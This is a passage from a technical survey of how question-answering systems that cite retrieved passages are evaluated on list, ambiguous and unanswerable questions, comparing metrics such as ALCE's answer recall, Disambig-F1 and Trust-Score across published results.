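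These figures overstate how many answers the passages support, because a passage can contain an answer's name without supporting the answer. For example, any passage that mentions Australia would count for the Seattle Storm question. In 2022, Amouyal and colleagues found that the top 200 passages from a dense retriever contained 55.2% of the answers but included only 30.2% of the passages they had identified as evidence. The true share of supported answers probably lies between the two, since other passages can also support an answer.

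### Citations on list, factoid and yes/no questions

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared how models cite sources when answering different types of question. They required each claim to be followed by a citation containing a document's identifier and an exact quotation from it. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, with three methods. In the simplest, they only asked for this format in the prompt. In another, they restricted the model's output during generation so that it could produce only valid citations and exact quotations. In the third, they let the model write freely and then replaced inexact quotations with the closest match in the cited document.

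The models cited sources least on yes/no questions. With only a prompt, the citation rate on these questions was 35.6% in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and 52.5% in ExpertQA, whose questions come from 32 fields. Models often answered yes or no without naming a source. Restricting the output raised the rates to 90.4% and 73.4%.

The effect on the answers depended on the type of question. These are the answer scores on BioASQ, which do not take the citations into account:

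| Question type | No citations | Prompt only | Quotations corrected afterwards | Output restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (macro-F1) | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| Factoid (ROUGE-L) | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| List (ROUGE-L) | 30.7 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 46.2 |

Answers to factoid and list questions improved when the system enforced citations, but yes/no answers got worse. The yes/no score fell from 81.8 with a prompt alone to 63.9 with enforced citations, which looks like a real loss of accuracy. Yeginbergen and colleagues dismiss the higher score as an artefact of missing citations, but leaving out a citation cannot turn a wrong "yes" into a right one. Part of the drop may come from the system's fallback reply that it cannot answer, which it gave to 5% of BioASQ questions when the output was restricted.

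The list scores are not comparable with ALCE's because they use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the reference answer names four genes and a system gives the same four in reverse, the answer scores 25 instead of 100. ROUGE-L can show that answers became more like the reference, but not how many items were right.

The models also mostly cited the documents they were given first. Each BioASQ question came with five documents, and about 82% of the citations pointed to the first two. Almost no response cited all the relevant documents. This may be harmless for a yes/no or factoid question, where one good source can be enough. But some answers to a list question may appear only in the fourth or fifth document, and a model that doesn't use those documents will either omit the answers or give them without a proper source. Yeginbergen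 and colleagues do not break down these figures by question type, so the size of the effect on lists is unknown.

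## Ambiguous questions

Unlike a list question, an ambiguous question has answers that belong to different readings. To distinguish ambiguity from variety, *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a question is ambiguous if two of its valid answers cannot both be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta cannot both be the capital of the same Georgia. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not ambiguous because the possible answers "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all true at once.

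A scorer that treated the question of where the Colosseum is as ambiguous would penalise a system for answering "Rome" and leaving out "Europe". AmbigQA treats "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because its answers include a peak, a state and a country, although these describe the same place at different scales. Lee and colleagues relabelled 1,679 AmbigQA questions and accepted 414 as ambiguous. They count 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but that fail their test.

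Some questions are hard to classify. ASQA's best-known example, "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?", arguably fails the test for ambiguity, because Charles X and Louis-Philippe both ruled that year. The two answers conflict only if the question assumes a single ruler. ASQA also contains "What are the neighboring countries of South Korea?" *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (Amplayo, Webster and colleagues, 2022) classes this as a question with a set of answers. The question's reference readings ask about the neighbour to the north (North Korea) and the neighbour to the south (Japan), so it looks like a list question. It is ambiguous about whether a country across the sea counts as a neighbour, but the reference readings don't address this.

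### From AmbigQA to ASQA

Min and colleagues' annotators rewrote each ambiguous question once for every reading they found and gave each rewrite a short answer. For example, they rewrote "Who directed Scarface?" as "Who directed the 1932 film Scarface?" (Howard Hawks) and "Who directed the 1983 film Scarface?" (Brian De Palma).

Of the 14,042 AmbigQA questions, 7,207 were marked as ambiguous by at least one annotator, and these had 2 to 46 readings each. To build ASQA, Stelmakh and colleagues removed the 417 questions with more than six readings. They then dropped another 474 because their own annotators doubted the readings, which left 6,316.

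Annotators wrote the long reference answers using each question's possible readings, the short answers and the relevant Wikipedia pages. They took about 15 minutes per question, and the software warned them if a short answer was missing from their text. The long answers average 65 words, and each development and test question has two, written by different people.

Stelmakh and colleagues also had people answer 200 of the development questions without seeing the readings. They had to work out the possible readings themselves and then search for the answers. Their texts contained only 51.8% of the reference short answers, compared with 98.4% for the annotators who had the readings. A system isn't given the readings either, so it is unreasonable to expect it to score near 100%.

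### Two ways to check the answer

The simpler measure, which ALCE uses as its answer recall for ASQA, looks for each reference short answer as a substring of the system's text. If question *k* of *N* has *n* readings, then:

$$\text{answer recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} t_{k,i}$$

Here *t* is 1 if the text contains the short answer for reading *i* or one of its listed aliases, and 0 otherwise. The measure does not depend on what the text says about the matched name or date.

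The other measure, Disambig-F1, takes the interpretation of the question into account. A model trained to find answers in a given text receives the system's answer as its text, along with the question rewritten for one interpretation. The scorer compares the model's output with the reference short answer by the words they share, and this score replaces *t* in the formula. If the output is "De Palma" and the reference is "Brian De Palma", word precision is 1, word recall is 2/3 and the score, their harmonic mean, is 0.8.

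Stelmakh and colleagues caution that both measures capture only recall. Adding an invented third *Scarface* film to an answer would not lower its score on the substring test. It might lower the Disambig-F1 score, because the extra director could lead the reading model to extract the wrong name.

They also had people judge, for 45 questions, whether each reading could be answered correctly from the text. The other scores in this table cover the whole development set, except that the third row covers the 200 questions answered without the readings:

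| Source of the answer (2022) | Words | Substring recall | Disambig-F1 | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the top retrieved passage | 197 | 45.0 | 25.8 | 36.1 |
| T5, trained on ASQA, with five passages | 72 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 28.0 |
| People without the readings | 74 | 51.8 | 39.0 | 52.7 |
| People with the readings | 65 | 98.4 | 77.4 | 94.3 |

Disambig-F1 scores are too low for good answers. The reference answers score 77.4, although people could use them to answer 94.3% of the questions' interpretations. Stelmakh and colleagues give two likely reasons: the reading-comprehension model was trained on a different kind of text, and the answers to the other interpretations distract it.

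They argue that these errors do not affect comparisons, because Disambig-F1 and the human judgments correlated at 0.994 across six sources of answers. But the human scores of those sources range from 8 to 94, and almost any sensible measure would correlate strongly over such a range. The two automatic systems in the table are much closer together, and T5 scores slightly higher than the copied passage on Disambig-F1 but 8 points lower in the human judgments. The small human sample may explain the difference.

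Substring recall has the opposite weakness, since it rewards length. In *Model Analysis & Evaluation for Ambiguous Question Answering*, Papakostas and Papadopoulou (2023) found that joining five retrieved passages, about 517 words in total, gave a substring recall of 50.8, while the best model they trained on ASQA scored 30.3 with answers of about 60 words. Stelmakh and colleagues' overall score guards against this by combining Disambig-F1 with ROUGE-L, which falls when an answer is much longer than the reference.

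ALCE reports only the substring measure. Gao and colleagues omit the question-based measure, Disambig-F1, because they found it "not as stable", but they give no figures. Instability would not be surprising, because several names or dates can fit the question's general form, and a small change in wording could change which one the reading model picks. But without Disambig-F1, none of ALCE's correctness scores for ASQA measures whether the system matched each answer to the right interpretation of the question.

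### A hard case: who directed *Scarface*?

Suppose a system has two passages, one from the Wikipedia article on the 1932 film, which names Hawks as its director, and one from the article on the 1983 film, which names De Palma. The table scores four possible answers, assuming that the entailment model and the reading model make no mistakes:

| Answer | Substring recall | Disambig-F1 | Citation recall | Citation precision |
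|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks directed the 1932 film (cites the 1932 article). De Palma directed the 1983 film (cites the 1983 article). | 2/2 | 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Hawks directed the 1983 film (cites the 1983 article). De Palma directed the 1932 film (cites the 1932 article). | 2/2 | 0 | 0/2 | 0/2 |
| De Palma directed the 1983 film (cites the 1983 article). | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Hawks directed *Scarface* (cites the 1932 article). De Palma directed *Scarface* (cites the 1983 article). | 2/2 | 0 to 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 |

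The second answer swaps the two films, so both its sentences are false. It still gets full marks on the substring test because it contains both names. The citation check catches the error, partly because Gao and colleagues put the article's title in front of each passage in ALCE's scoring. A 100-word passage from the middle of an article may not mention the film's year, but a title such as "Scarface (1983 film)" supplies it.

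The third answer covers just one reading of the question. Its citation scores are perfect because they depend only on what the system wrote, and answer recall is the only measure that shows something is missing. The person asking may well have meant the 1932 film, in which case the answer is wrong for them even though the citation supports it.

Both sentences in the fourth answer are true and supported, but the reader cannot tell which director goes with which film. The answer gets perfect scores on all of ALCE's measures, while its Disambig-F1 could be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on whether the reading model guesses or gives no answer. This answer is the best argument for a measure that tests each interpretation of the question separately.

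Leaving out the year also makes the citation check easier to pass. "Howard Hawks directed *Scarface*" follows from the article on the 1932 film, but it would also follow from a passage in the article on the 1983 film that calls that film a remake of Hawks's. "*Scarface* is about the rise and fall of a gangster" fits both articles. A citation to the article on the wrong film would count as precise for either sentence.

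A sentence can also blend the two films, as in "Howard Hawks directed *Scarface*, which stars Al Pacino", with citations to both articles. The evaluator joins the passages before checking, so the entailment model has to detect that they describe different films. T5 made a similar mistake in one output that Stelmakh and colleagues examined. When asked whom the mother of dragons was married to, it gave the character from *A Song of Ice and Fire* the name and occupation of a woman from another book series about dragons.

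Real outputs also pass the substring test by accident. The dataset has five readings of the question "When was under God added to the Pledge of Allegiance?", and the answer to two of them is June 14, 1954. T5 wrote a short history of the pledge that included this date but never mentioned the words "under God". This output would score 2/5 on the substring test, about the same as ChatGPT's average in ALCE.

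### ALCE's results on ASQA in 2023

Gao and colleagues report the following scores:

| System (2023) | Answer recall | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| ChatGPT, closed-book with post-hoc citations | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| ChatGPT, summaries of 10 passages | 43.3 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4, 5 passages | 41.3 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 44.4 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
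| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B, 5 passages | 41.5 | 62.9 | 61.3 |

ChatGPT lost only 2 points of answer recall when it worked without passages, but 47 points of citation recall.

The small gap in answer recall probably reflects how much ChatGPT had learned in training. The questions are real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, and the substring test requires only a name or a date. Passages made a much larger difference for a model that had learned less. The T5 model that Stelmakh and colleagues trained scored 10.3 closed-book and 41.0 with five passages.

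Retrieval also held back the version of ChatGPT that had passages, because the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the short answers. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2023), in *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*, point out that this is commonly because the highest-ranked passages tend to repeat the same answer. For example, a search for *Scarface* might return five passages about the 1983 film and none about the 1932 film.

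Giving GPT-4 more passages helped only a little. The top 20 passages contained 70.3% of the short answers, but GPT-4's answer recall was 44.4%, so it left out more than a third of the answers in those passages.

Citation recall is a harder test for closed-book answers because a passage has to support the whole sentence, not just the name. Gao and colleagues found that many sentences in these answers were correct but did not resemble any retrieved passage. Ambiguity may add to the problem, because a sentence that names both directors of *Scarface* will usually need two sources, but Gao and colleagues' post-hoc method attaches only one passage to each sentence.

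The post-hoc search is probably not the main cause of ChatGPT's low closed-book citation recall. In another test, a small model trained on ASQA wrote its answers from five passages, and the same search then added the citations. Citation recall was 58.1, more than twice ChatGPT's score, although answer recall was only 28.4. The comparison is imperfect because the two models write differently, but it suggests that sentences written from passages are much easier to match with a source afterwards.

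Answer recall varies little among the systems in the table, from 38.3 to 44.4. The people who had to find the readings themselves reached only 51.8, so some of the readings the systems missed may be ones that few people would think of, or that are wrong.

### Faults in the reference readings

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) examined the AmbigQA readings by hand and built a corrected set, AmbigQA-HQ. It has 100 questions, 96 from AmbigQA and four new. They required each rewritten question to have exactly one answer, which also had to be valid for the original question. They merged rewrites that led to the same answer, added missing readings and checked the facts.

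Their examples show how faulty readings would distort answer recall under ALCE's rule:

| Question | Fault in AmbigQA | Effect on answer recall |
|---|---|---|
| What is the latest version of iPhone software? | Three release dates treated as three readings | An answer with the one latest version gets 1/3 |
| When did "The Haves and the Have Nots" start? | Dates of three later episodes added to those of the TV series and the stage play | An answer with both real readings gets 2/5 |
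| Who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart"? | Four readings lead to Jim Steinman and two to Bonnie Tyler | Steinman alone gets 4/6, Tyler alone 2/6 |
| When was the first "Texas Chainsaw Massacre" movie made? | Filming dated to July 1974 instead of July–August 1973 | The correct filming date gets no credit |

The iPhone question is a common type. Papakostas and Papadopoulou found ASQA questions whose only ambiguity was which year "last year" or "this year" meant. They object to training on such questions because a system that uses a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia would normally treat the snapshot's date as the present.

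These faults don't affect citation recall or precision, because neither metric uses the reference answers. A system that names the latest iPhone software and cites a passage that supports it would have perfect citation scores and an answer recall of 1/3. When an answer to an ambiguous question has good citations but low answer recall, the reference readings are worth checking before concluding that the system is at fault.

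It is hard to say how common the faults are. Tang and colleagues do not report how many questions they examined or what share they rejected. Stelmakh and colleagues dropped about 7% of their questions over doubtful readings, but some of those doubts may have been mistaken, and their annotators evidently missed some faults.

Model scores give indirect evidence. Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to list every plausible answer to each question without giving it any passages. They compared its list with only the reference answers that it reliably gave when asked the rewritten question. Precision was 54.9 and recall 61.1 on 1,000 ordinary AmbigQA questions, compared with 79.2 and 68.6 on AmbigQA-HQ.

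Precision rose much more than recall, which is consistent with the original readings omitting many valid answers, so that these were scored as wrong. But the corrected set also contains different questions, chosen because they are clearly ambiguous. Scoring the same 96 questions with both the old and the new readings would separate the two effects.

Merging readings with the same answer makes sense for counting answers but can hide a missing citation. Rick Kriseman won the mayoral elections in St. Petersburg, Florida, in 2013 and 2017. ASQA lists these as two readings, and each victory needs its own evidence. If an evaluator merges the readings, a passage about 2017 would count as sufficient evidence, and a reader who had asked about 2013 would have no source.

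### Stating the condition of each answer

A system can clarify its answer to an ambiguous question by stating when each part applies. Sun and colleagues give the example "Where is the home stadium of the Michigan Wolverines?" To answer usefully, a system would state that the football team plays at Michigan Stadium and the basketball teams play at the Crisler Center, instead of just naming the two buildings.

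In *CondAmbigQA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a benchmark of 200 questions from ALCE's ASQA set. For each question, they retrieved 20 Wikipedia fragments. GPT-4o then drafted a list of conditions (sets of constraints that must hold for an answer to be correct), each with its answer and supporting fragments. Human reviewers corrected the drafts.

Their own example shows how easily a condition can be wrong. For "Who was the king of England in 1688?", they give James II for the period before the Glorious Revolution and say that William III became king in December 1688, after accepting the Declaration of Rights. But William accepted the declaration and the crown in February 1689 by the modern calendar. Checking an answer only for "William III" would not detect this error.

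Li and colleagues tested models in three set-ups: answering directly, working out the conditions before answering, and answering with the reference conditions in the prompt. A language model graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.39 respectively, so considering conditions helped even when the model had to find them itself.

The citations did not improve in the same way. They scored 0.05 to 0.08 for direct answers and 0.04 to 0.08 when the five small models found their own conditions. With the reference conditions, four of these models scored about 0.2 and the fifth scored 0.09. GPT-4o and another large model reached only 0.08 to 0.09 with conditions they found themselves. The reference conditions may have helped partly by hinting at where to look, because the annotators had drawn them from the same fragments that counted as correct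 citations.

This citation score measures recall against a fixed list of reference fragments and does not penalize extra citations, so a system that cited all 20 fragments every time would score 1.

A better check would test the condition and the answer together. For *Scarface*, the hypothesis should be "Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film *Scarface*", not just "Howard Hawks directed *Scarface*". ALCE's entailment check already does this when the sentence includes the year. If a system puts the condition in a heading, such as "1932 film", and gives only the name below it, the scorer would have to combine the two, much as it combines a list item with its question.

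The evaluator would also have to average over the readings in the reference instead of the statements in the answer. If *g* is 1 when the system gives the right answer for reading *i* and clearly ties it to that reading, and *h* is 1 when the cited passages support that answer under that reading, the score would be:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i h_i$$

The four *Scarface* answers would then score 1, 0, 1/2 and 0, which matches their usefulness much better than any of ALCE's separate scores. Finding *g* is difficult because an automatic scorer would need a model to match each part of the answer to a reading, so it could have the same kind of instability that led Gao and colleagues to drop Disambig-F1.

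### Asking the user

A system can ask which reading the user means instead of covering every one. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) gives the example of a user asking "Who won?", a question with too many readings to cover in one paragraph. The model replies by asking which competition or event the user has in mind.

Asking the user to clarify is less helpful when a question has only one sensible reading. Lee and colleagues mention a system that responds to the Colosseum question by asking whether the user means the city or the country. More than half of the AmbigQA development and test questions have several answers, so a system that asked whenever it found more than one would also interrupt people often.

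Tang and colleagues suggest choosing how to respond to an ambiguous question based on which answers the model can supply. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The model should return a clarifying question if it can supply both answers, answer if it can supply only one, and decline if it can supply neither. This rule avoids clarifying questions whose replies the model could not use, but a model that can supply the answer for only one film will confidently give that answer.

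One way to find out what a model knows is to have it list possible answers six times and write a more specific question for each answer. The model then answers each new question ten times, and an answer stays on the list only if at least 60% of the replies match it. On AmbigQA-HQ, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's precision from 60.3 with a single list to 81.9, with almost no change in recall, but it made little difference for GPT-5.5. The method never consults a source, so it cannot catch an error that the model repeats consistently. A system with citations could also require a passage that supports the answer to each specific question.

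ALCE would give a clarifying question the worst possible score. "Do you mean the 1932 film or the 1983 film?" contains neither director's name, so answer recall is 0. It also counts as a sentence without a citation, so citation recall is 0. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their audit of search engines by removing questions to the user before scoring, but that leaves nothing to score when a response contains only a question.

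If a system responds with a clarifying question, a fair evaluation would need a second turn. The evaluator could pick one of the reference readings, reply "the 1932 film", and score the next answer and its citations as for any single-answer question. Repeating this for every reading and averaging the scores would show whether the system can support all of them. The options in the clarifying question may also need sources, since a system could offer a choice between the 1932 film and a 1975 film that doesn't exist.

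When a question has two readings, a system can give both answers in two short sentences, which saves the user from having to clarify. Asking the user which reading they meant is most useful when there are dozens, as with the AmbigQA question that has 46. ASQA excludes every question with more than six readings, so its results provide little evidence about the cases where asking would help most.

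## Questions the retrieved passages cannot answer

A system may correctly identify which film the user means but retrieve only passages about the other one. It can then reply that it found no answer, or name the director from memory with no passage to cite. ALCE's correctness score gives full marks to the remembered name and none to the refusal. A low score also does not show whether the search or the writing model caused the failure.

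### How much depends on the search

Gao and colleagues measured how many of the reference answers the retrieved passages contained, using the same rules as for a system's answers. For a system that takes everything from its passages, these figures are ceilings:

| Passages | ASQA, answer recall | QAMPARI, recall-5 | ELI5, share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 35.1 | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Top 5 | 56.8 | 31.6 | 9.6 |
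| Top 20 | 70.3 | 49.7 | 19.3 |
| Top 100 | 78.4 | 65.6 | 31.8 |

The ceiling depends heavily on the retriever. The QAMPARI figures come from GTR. With DPR, an older retriever, the top five passages reach only 17.6.

A system that answers from memory can exceed the ceiling. Closed-book ChatGPT narrowly exceeded it on QAMPARI, with a recall-5 of 32.9, and on ELI5 it covered about twice as many claims as the top five passages did.

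To find out what better retrieval would achieve, Gao and colleagues built near-ideal sets of five passages. They started with the five passages out of the top 100 that individually contained the most reference answers, then swapped passages in and out as long as this raised the total. The final sets contained as many reference answers as all 100 passages. ChatGPT's scores changed as follows:

| Dataset (2023) | Ceiling | Correctness | Citation recall |
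|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 56.8 → 78.4 | 40.4 → 48.9 | 73.6 → 74.5 |
| QAMPARI | 31.6 → 65.6 | 20.8 → 37.0 | 20.5 → 24.1 |
| ELI5 | 9.6 → 31.8 | 12.0 → 21.3 | 51.1 → 57.8 |

Poor retrieval evidently accounted for much of the low correctness on QAMPARI and ELI5, but the writing model was also partly responsible. On QAMPARI, ChatGPT's recall-5 was 66% of the ceiling with ordinary passages and 56% with the near-ideal ones, so it left more of the available answers unused.

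Citation recall barely changed on ASQA and QAMPARI, perhaps partly because Gao and colleagues selected passages for these two datasets by string matching, which does not guarantee that a passage supports the answer.

### Which questions are answerable

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) proposes Trust-Score, a measure intended to evaluate the writing model separately from the retriever. Under this measure, a question is answerable if the retrieved passages support at least one reference answer. For any other question, the right response is to refuse, for example by apologising that the search results contain no answer.

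For short answers, the check has two steps. A program searches the passage for the reference answer as a string, and if it finds a match, an entailment model tests whether the passage supports the question and answer together. The second step rules out coincidental matches. For example, the reference answer to "How many state parks are there in Virginia?" is 38, and one passage mentions "38 miles" of the Appalachian Trail but doesn't give the number of state parks.

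With the top five passages, 610 of 948 ASQA questions and 295 of 1,000 QAMPARI questions were answerable. String matching alone would have counted 779 and 586 as answerable. For about half of the QAMPARI questions whose passages contained the name of a reference answer, the passages supported none of the reference answers, according to the entailment model. Gao and colleagues' ceilings therefore probably overstate how many answers a system could have given with a good citation.

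Requiring only one supported answer is lenient for list questions. If the passages support just one of a question's 13 reference answers, the question still counts as answerable, and a system that gives that one answer can get full marks for correctness.

### How Trust-Score works

Trust-Score is the plain average of three scores, for correctness, refusals and citations.

The correctness score ignores reference answers that the passages do not contain. If *G* is the set of reference answers, *D* the set of answers in the passages and *R* the set of answers the system gave, the score for one question is:

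$$a = \frac{|G \cap D \cap R|}{|G \cap D|}$$

Suppose a question has four reference answers and the passages contain two of them. Three systems could respond like this:

| Answers given | Raw recall | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| The two in the passages | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| The two in the passages and two from memory | 4/4 | 2/2 |
| Only the two that are not in the passages | 2/4 | 0/2 |

Raw recall is 50% for the system that kept to its passages and 100% for the one that added two answers from memory. After the correction, both have 100%. But if each answer counts as a separate statement, the second system's citation recall cannot exceed 2/4, because it has no passage to cite for the two answers from memory.

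To get a score for the whole dataset, Song and colleagues add up *a* over the questions that are answerable and that the system answered. They divide the sum by the number of answered questions for a kind of precision, and by the number of answerable questions for a kind of recall. The harmonic mean of the two simplifies to:

$$\text{correctness F1} = \frac{2\sum a_i}{N_{\text{answered}} + N_{\text{answerable}}}$$

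The refusal score is the average of two F1 scores, one for answering the answerable questions and one for refusing the unanswerable ones. The first is calculated like correctness F1, except that every answerable question the system answers counts as 1, even if the answer is wrong. Answering an unanswerable question therefore lowers both the refusal score and correctness F1, which are two of the three parts of Trust-Score.

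A system that never refuses gets a refusal score of 39.2 on ASQA, and one that always refuses gets 26.3. On QAMPARI, where most questions are unanswerable, never refusing gets 22.8 and always refusing gets 41.4. A score of about 40 can therefore come from never refusing on ASQA or from always refusing on QAMPARI.

The citation score is citation F1, calculated much as in ALCE but only over the questions the system answered.

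### Results from 2024

Song and colleagues gave each model five passages and an instruction to refuse if the passages did not contain the answer. They also trained small open models to do better on Trust-Score. These are some of the results on ASQA, where 64% of questions were answerable:

| Model (2024) | Questions answered | Correctness | Refusals | Citations | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
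| GPT-3.5 | 71.2% | 52.9 | 66.1 | 83.9 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 63.0 | 61.9 | 84.4 | 69.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.6% | 60.0 | 64.8 | 68.4 | 64.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8b, prompted | 1.5% | 3.0 | 28.6 | 86.5 | 39.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8b, trained | 56.4% | 53.9 | 65.5 | 88.3 | 69.2 |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model nearly matched GPT-4. It scored much higher on QAMPARI (55.3, against 40.4 for GPT-4 and 39.8 for Claude), largely because GPT-4 and Claude answered about 70% of the questions when fewer than 30% were answerable. On ELI5, GPT-4 scored 49.3 and the trained model 46.9.

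The training used about 19,000 pairs of responses and direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. The preferred response stated the reference answers that the passages supported, with citations, or refused if the passages supported none. The other response had a fault, such as a citation that did not support its statement or a needless refusal.

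The comparison favours the trained models because their training questions came from the same three datasets as the test questions, and the same entailment model was used to label which were answerable. ExpertQA is a fairer test because it was not part of the training. There the trained LLaMA-3-8b and GPT-4 scored almost the same, at 54.9 and 54.7.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Without the instruction to refuse, GPT-4 answered 88% of QAMPARI questions instead of 73%, and its Trust-Score fell from 40.4 to 32.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0 for both correctness and citations on QAMPARI without the instruction, and 28.4 and 32.8 with it. Since it scored 0 across about 700 answers, it most likely wrote its lists in a format the scorer could not parse.

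### Later results

Other researchers have since adopted the measure. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025), for example, uses it as a refinement of ALCE.

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers, supporting citations and appropriate refusals. They trained it first on 300 answerable questions and then on 3,000 mixed ones. The two stages together gave better results than the second stage alone in 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset. Even before this training, models that reason before answering had a higher Trust-Score than their ordinary versions in 8 of 9 combinations, mostly because they were better at recognising unanswerable questions.

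The training did not always teach a model when to refuse. One version of LLaMA-3.1-8b went from answering almost no questions to answering all of them, so its refusal score on ASQA was 39.2, the same as for any system that never refuses.

The average can also hide a large trade-off. Sim and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen-3-8b model already trained with a method like Song and colleagues'. On ASQA, citation F1 rose from 77.0 to 94.9 and correctness fell from 63.2 to 47.6, but Trust-Score barely changed, from 68.4 to 68.5. Sim and colleagues suggest that their strict rewards led models to give only their one or two most confident answers.

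More recent commercial models have not done much better on the total. In *CAGE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on ASQA, with and without an extra step. In this step, a separate 9-billion-parameter model reads the passages and maps each answer they support to the supporting passages. The commercial model then writes its reply from this map, and the system refuses to answer if the map is empty.

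| System (July 2026) | Correctness | Refusals | Citations | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.2 | 61.5 | 70.7 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with map | 61.4 | 70.1 | 92.3 | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 69.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with map | 65.3 | 70.1 | 94.5 | 76.6 |

When used directly, both models were more correct than GPT-4 was in 2024, but their citation scores were more than 10 points lower. The two studies may have prompted the models differently, so this does not show that newer models cite worse.

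The map raised the citation scores by more than 20 points and lowered correctness by about 5. The loss was larger on ExpertQA, where GPT-5.5's correctness fell from 46.7 to 32.9 while its Trust-Score rose from 50.3 to 64.6. Some of the loss comes from the map, which failed to preserve the supporting evidence in 15% of cases on average, and the commercial model cannot recover an answer that the map leaves out. The two systems with a map also have the same refusal score, as one would expect if the mapping model determines when they refuse.

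Yan and colleagues also split the ASQA answers into single facts and checked each one against all five passages together. The passages did not support 38.0% of GPT-5.5's facts or 40.9% of Claude's. With the map, the unsupported shares were 7.2% and 5.8%.

### Should a system answer from memory?

Many of those unsupported facts may well be true. Someone who asks who directed the 1932 *Scarface* would probably prefer "Howard Hawks" without a source to a refusal, but Trust-Score scores the refusal higher if the passages do not name him. Song and colleagues concede in a footnote that in many applications, a model is expected to use what it knows and retrieve documents only to improve on it.

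One argument for crediting only answers found in the retrieved passages is that the task is like a reading comprehension test, where answers have to come from the text and not from what the candidate already knew. Rewarding remembered answers would make it impossible to tell how well a model reads. This argument is convincing for measurement, and for a product that must answer from a company's own documents. It does not show that a general assistant should withhold a correct answer that is missing from the passages.

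A system could also label its sources, for instance by writing: "The passages do not cover the 1932 film, but from memory, Howard Hawks directed it." The label tells readers what they can check, but Trust-Score does not reward it. The sentence has no citation, so it lowers citation recall, and if the passages support no other reference answer, the response counts as a failure to refuse.

Reporting raw and corrected recall together would serve both purposes. In the example with four reference answers, the system that kept to its passages would score 50% on raw recall and 100% on corrected recall, while the one that added two answers from memory would score 100% on both. Developers could then decide whether they want the extra answers.

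A separate problem is that a question counts as "unanswerable" whenever the passages support no answer on the reference list. When the list is out of date, as it is for the question about Clemson's last championship, a system may find the current answer, cite a passage that supports it and still lose marks for not refusing.

This probably happens often on ELI5, where the reference consists of three claims taken from one forum user's reply. Only 207 of the 1,000 questions counted as answerable, yet GPT-4 answered 615 and had a citation F1 of 61.8. If the passages had supported statements only in its answers to the answerable questions, its citation recall would have been at most 34% and its F1 at most about 50%. So GPT-4 must have found support for some of what it wrote in reply to questions counted as unanswerable. Some of that may have been background, but some was probably a sound explanation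 that the forum user had not thought of.

### How refusals distort citation scores

Two systems can cite equally well but get very different citation scores because one refuses more often. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are answerable. When either system answers, its citation recall is 90% on the answerable questions and 30% on the other 40. The first system answers all 100 questions, while the second refuses the 40 unanswerable ones.

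| System | Refusals left out (Trust-Score) | Refusals score 0 (ALCE) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all 100 | 66% | 66% |
| Refuses the 40 unanswerable | 90% | 54% |

The cautious system leads by 24 points under Trust-Score's rule but trails by 12 under ALCE's, because ALCE treats a refusal as an uncited sentence.

In an extreme case from Song and colleagues' results, the prompted LLaMA-3-8b had a higher citation F1 on ASQA than GPT-4 (86.5 versus 84.4), but it answered only 14 of the 948 questions, while GPT-4 answered 823. Anyone who saw only the citation scores would think LLaMA-3-8b was the better model.

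The same effect makes it hard to tell what training has improved. When Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8b without the unanswerable questions, it answered every ASQA question and its citation F1 was 81.4. When they included those questions, it answered 56% and its citation F1 was 88.3. The model may have learned to cite more carefully, or it may just have stopped answering the questions whose answers were hardest to support with citations.

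Models that refuse more questions do not always get higher citation scores, because models also differ in how they cite. In *FinRAG-12B* (2026), a study of question answering for banks, the untrained base model refused 4.3% of questions, the trained model 12.0% and GPT-4.1 20.2%. The base model refused the fewest questions but had the highest citation quality, 80.2 against 73.1 for the trained model. The paper attributes this to the base model citing many passages whether or not they were relevant.

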